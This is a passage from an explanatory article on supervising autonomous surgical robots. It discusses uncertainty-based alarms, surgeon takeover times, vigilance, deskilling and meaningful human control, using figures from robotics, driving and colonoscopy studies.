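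They trained five copies of the same network on the same simulated examples, each from a different random starting point. The robot follows the average of the five predictions. The disagreement in position is

variance = (1/5) × Σ (distance of each prediction from the average)².

Suppose the five networks output movements of 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 mm in the same direction. The average is 10 mm, and the variance is (4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4)/5 = 2 square millimetres. After the first movement, the networks output 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6 mm, and the variance falls to 0.4 square millimetres.

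The variance alone was a poor indicator of failure. Its change between the first two predictions was much more informative, because the networks' outputs usually became more similar in successful trials. The robot therefore requests a human if the variance does not fall enough. Since the comparison needs two predictions, the robot has already started to move the tissue when it makes this request.

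Thompson and colleagues set the thresholds on 30 trials and then ran 40 more. Without help, the robot would have failed in 21 of the 40. They compared alarms based on position, on rotation, and on either one.

| Alarm based on | Failures caught | Failures missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 19 of 21 | 2 of 21 | 4 of 19 |
| Rotation | 19 of 21 | 2 of 21 | 8 of 19 |
| Either | 20 of 21 | 1 of 21 | 9 of 19 |

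With the position alarm, the failure rate fell from 52.5% to 5%, a good result for the robot and human together. The robot completed 15 of the 40 trials by itself and a person finished 23 by teleoperation, so the lower rate does not mean that the robot became better at the task. The alarm missed two of 21 failures, so its true miss rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 30%.

The best alarm depends on how much harm a false one does. Thompson and colleagues would minimize

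missed failures + P × false alarms,

where P is the chance that an unnecessary interruption causes a failure somewhere else, for example by distracting a surgeon who is helping another patient. The position alarm scores 2 + 4P on their results and the combined alarm 1 + 9P. These are equal when P is 0.2. The combined alarm is therefore better only if fewer than one in five false alarms cause a failure.

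An alarm threshold may also need resetting for a new task. When a person controlled one arm and the robot the other, the position alarm triggered a request for help in seven of 10 trials, although help was needed in only one. The rotation alarm triggered a request only in that trial.

### Cutting a movement short

A robot can also respond to uncertainty by processing the scene again, without involving the surgeon. *Trajectory Divergence Horizon Decision* does this for VLAs that start from random noise and refine it into a series of small movements. The software produces two series from almost identical noise and measures the gap between them at each step. A large gap means the prediction is unstable. The robot carries out only the steps before the gap becomes too large or grows too suddenly, then predicts again from fresh images.

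Suppose the gaps at four successive steps are 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.09, and the software stops when a gap is more than twice the previous one. The fourth gap is three times the third, so the robot carries out the first three steps and predicts again.

On phantoms, this raised success from 11 to 16 of 20 trials when the robot had to lift and cut out tissue, and from 11 to 12 of 20 with a needle. Even the larger difference could be chance (p ≈ 0.18 by Fisher's exact test). Another comparison suggests that part of the benefit comes simply from shorter bursts of movement. With bursts fixed at the best length for each task, the robot completed 6 of 10 tissue cuts, compared with 7 of 10 when the length varied.

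The robot shortened its movements more during cutting, when the tissue shifts most, than during lifting. This is sensible, although there were too few trials to show how much it helps.

Both methods detect instability or disagreement, but a model can be wrong without either. Five networks trained on the same examples may share a mistake. Neither method can detect that the surgeon named the wrong vessel, because the model would be confidently following the command it was given.

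### How far a tool travels before anyone reacts

If these checks fail, the surgeon has to take over from a robot that is still moving. *STITCH* (2024), which describes a suturing robot at Level 2, assumes a surgeon "ready to take over at a moment's notice". The length of that moment matters, because the tool keeps moving until the surgeon reacts:

distance = speed × reaction time.

With an illustrative reaction time of 1.5 seconds, a tool moving at 5 mm per second travels 7.5 mm before the surgeon acts, so SuFIA's 5 mm pull would already be over.

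Few experiments have timed takeovers from surgical robots, so the figures here are indirect. In *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover*, Levendovics, Drexler and colleagues (2025) fitted a steering wheel to the hand controllers of a da Vinci console and asked 15 licensed drivers, none of them described as surgeons, to take control of a simulated self-driving car. The drivers kept their heads out of the console and typed a text message until an alarm sounded. In scenarios with a real hazard, the alarm sounded three seconds before the car would reach a pedestrian.

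The drivers took an average of 2.7 seconds to touch the controls in runs without a collision and 2.82 seconds in runs with one. At 5 mm per second, a surgical tool would travel 13.5 mm in 2.7 seconds. To limit that distance to 1 mm, the tool could move at no more than 0.37 mm per second, so a 5 mm pull would take 13.5 seconds. That speed may be acceptable for one delicate pull but not for a whole operation.

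A surgeon already watching the screen might react faster than someone typing on a phone. But the drivers had an alarm and knew they would have to respond, so the experiment is closer to a handback than to a surgeon noticing a mistake that sets off no alarm. The 2.7 seconds also cover only the time until the drivers first touched the controls, by which point they may not have done anything useful.

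Reaction time did not explain which drivers crashed. Levendovics and colleagues also asked the drivers what they remembered about the scene, such as the cause of the alarm and whether another car was coming. Drivers who knew more about their surroundings had fewer collisions in the last two of the four scenarios, but the relationship was weaker and not statistically significant across all four. With practice, the drivers' awareness improved slightly, but their reaction time did not.

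Knowing which vessel the robot is holding and where the needle points may matter as much to a surgeon as pressing the pedal quickly. A surgeon who takes over suddenly without knowing this could tear the wall of a vessel that the robot has gripped badly.

False alarms were also harmful. Collisions, most of them with the kerb, rose in the second scenario, where the pedestrian was safely on the pavement but another car was approaching. A surgeon who grabs the controls because of a false alarm could likewise pull on tissue that the robot was holding safely.

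Late warnings are another problem. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* cites an average driver reaction time of about 2.72 seconds. In its own road tests, two cars drifting out of their lane gave warnings only about half a second before crossing the line. A surgical robot that alerts the surgeon only after the needle has slipped would likewise leave too little time to react.

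### Watching for a mistake

In many of the failures above, the robot's software had not detected a problem, so no alarm would prompt people to act.

The nearest measurements again come from driving studies. In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, a simulated car began to steer wrongly without warning, and drivers pulled a lever when they wanted to take over. They did so in 85.6% of the analysed trials. The other 14.4% include trials with milder faults that ended before the driver would have needed to act, so not all of them are missed errors. The researchers measured how close the car was to leaving its lane at takeover, arguing that this reflects safety better than reaction time. A surgical study could measure how far the tool was from tissue it should not touch when the surgeon took over.

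Experience affects when people intervene. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) compared novices with more experienced operators as they supervised a robot navigating around obstacles. The novices relied on obvious signs, such as a robot stuck near a wall. The more experienced operators knew how the robot behaved and gave it more time to solve the problem itself. That patience is useful when a robot is lost in a corridor, but a surgeon who is familiar with a surgical robot could wait too long and let it tear a vessel.

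Errors in surgery can also be hard to notice. *Evaluating robotic actions* recorded the brain signals of people without medical training as they judged a robot's actions in a laparoscopic training exercise. Some mistakes, such as the wrong pressure, were so subtle that the researchers put small lights along the tissue to show when an action was poor. A surgeon would do better than these participants, but pressure is still hard to judge from an image, and a real operation has no such lights unless engineers build them.

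*Workflow disruptions in robot-assisted surgery* reports that surgeons tend to become absorbed in the console picture, especially while learning, and cannot clearly see the patient, the team or the robot's arms. Collisions between the arms, the bedside assistant and the patient are common. The bedside team can compensate by watching and speaking up, but may disengage when the robot leaves them less to do. These findings come from teleoperated surgery, where the surgeon's hands are busy throughout, but a surgeon who only watches an autonomous robot could also disengage.

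*The digital scalpel* argues that surgeons will probably become worse at detecting a robot's errors as they come to trust it, because this happens to people who supervise automated systems in aviation and other industries. This evidence is indirect, and surgeons may behave differently when a patient is bleeding in front of them. If the argument is right, a surgeon is more likely to miss an error by a robot that fails once in 1,000 stitches than by one that fails on every third, because the surgeon will usually have relaxed after watching hundreds of successful stitches.

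Automation can also free the surgeon's attention. In *A neurotechnological aid for semi-autonomous suction in robotic-assisted surgery*, a robot removed blood while the surgeon operated the main instruments. People finished the task faster and found it less mentally demanding than when they controlled the suction tool themselves. This arrangement seems safer than asking a surgeon to watch a robot sew for an hour, because the operator still has work to do and a reason to keep looking at the tissue.

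The da Vinci console already has a sensor that detects whether the surgeon's head is in place, and a robot could use it to pause at the next safe point whenever the surgeon looks away. The sensor cannot detect when a surgeon is looking at the screen but thinking about something else.

### Losing the skill to take over

Taking over from the robot is useful only if the surgeon can finish the operation. If a surgeon joins 50 bowels a year and a robot begins to do 45 of them, the surgeon would get less practice, and the remaining five would probably be the difficult ones that the robot could not do.

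The best-known evidence for such a loss comes from colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of six percentage points (95% interval about 1.5 to 10.5).

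One explanation is that the doctors had come to rely on the highlighted boxes and searched less carefully without them. Critics note that the study was observational, so the two groups of patients may have differed in ways the researchers could not fully correct for. The clinics were also busier in the second period, with 1,382 examinations in total, and tired or hurried doctors may find fewer growths whether or not they have used AI. Three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, so their habits may have changed more than their ability.

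The study supports concern about surgical robots only indirectly, because spotting a growth is a visual task and sewing an artery also takes manual skill. No one in the study delegated a physical movement to a machine.

*Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* says that decision support can help doctors take in information they would otherwise miss, but warns that trainees who receive continuous prompts may complete a procedure without learning the anatomy or what to do when something goes wrong. It proposes testing whether trainees still perform well "when guidance is removed". A hospital could apply the same test to qualified surgeons by having them sew some joins by hand each month, on phantoms if necessary, and comparing the results with earlier ones.

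### Approving every step or only the exceptions

Requiring a surgeon to approve every sub-task may not be the safest arrangement. With Nelson and colleagues' 29 sub-tasks per stitch, a join of 24 stitches would need 696 approvals, which would take about 35 minutes at three seconds each. By the end, the surgeon would probably be pressing the button out of habit. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* describes this as a shift from active reasoning to passive confirmation.

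The alternative is for the robot to continue unless it detects a problem. Thompson and colleagues prefer this because constant monitoring puts a heavy burden on the supervisor, who has to predict what the robot will do next. With this approach, the surgeon's involvement depends on the robot raising an alarm.

Suppose an operation has 100 movements, five of which would go wrong. At the position alarm's error rates, the robot would call for help about 25 times and miss 0.5 failures on average. A surgeon who approved every movement would be interrupted 100 times and would have to catch 90% of the failures to miss as few.

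But only four or five of the 25 calls would be necessary. In the tests on chicken and beef, 19 of 23 calls were necessary, because the robot was failing more than half the time. If the alarm's error rates stay the same as the robot improves, a much smaller share of its calls will be necessary, because there will be fewer real failures to detect. A surgeon who finds that four out of five calls are false may start to dismiss them.

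Both methods work better if surgeons approve only the steps that nobody can undo. With SRT-H, approving only the six clips and two cuts would let the surgeon check the tubes each time without also approving the instrument's trips back to its home position. The robot could still ask for help at any other moment. Because surgeons can remove some misplaced clips, a hospital might require approval for fewer of them, but it should still require approval for both cuts.

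### Meaningful human control

A surgeon can be present, press "approve" and have a stop pedal, yet have almost no influence on what happens. Ethicists use the term "meaningful human control", which became prominent in the debate about autonomous weapons, for a stronger requirement that the person must be able to change the outcome for good reasons and understand enough to be fairly held responsible for it.

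The surgeon's supervision becomes more demanding as the robot does more of the physical work. At Level 1 autonomy, the main requirement is that the robot does not wrongly restrict the surgeon's hands. At Level 2, the surgeon has to know when the robot is likely to fail at the chosen task. At Level 3, the surgeon also has to judge the robot's plan, which means seeing the relevant details and being able to reject the plan without endangering the patient.

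By this standard, STAR's operators had meaningful control over where the stitches went, but less control over whether both layers of bowel were in the jaws. SuFIA's written plan would give a surgeon little control over the grip on a vessel.

A surgeon also can't use a stop pedal to interrupt a movement that ends before they can react. The surgeon has to act beforehand, by approving the target, setting a force limit or deciding to do that part by hand.

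Researchers could test all this on phantoms before a robot reaches a patient. Without telling the surgeon, they could plant faults such as a gripper turned the wrong way or a highlight on the vessel next to the correct one, and record how many the surgeon stops and how far the tool has travelled by then. The faults should be rare and appear late in a long session, because a surgeon who expects one every few minutes will watch more closely than usual. If surgeons regularly stop a particular fault too late, the manufacturer should have the controller stop it instead.
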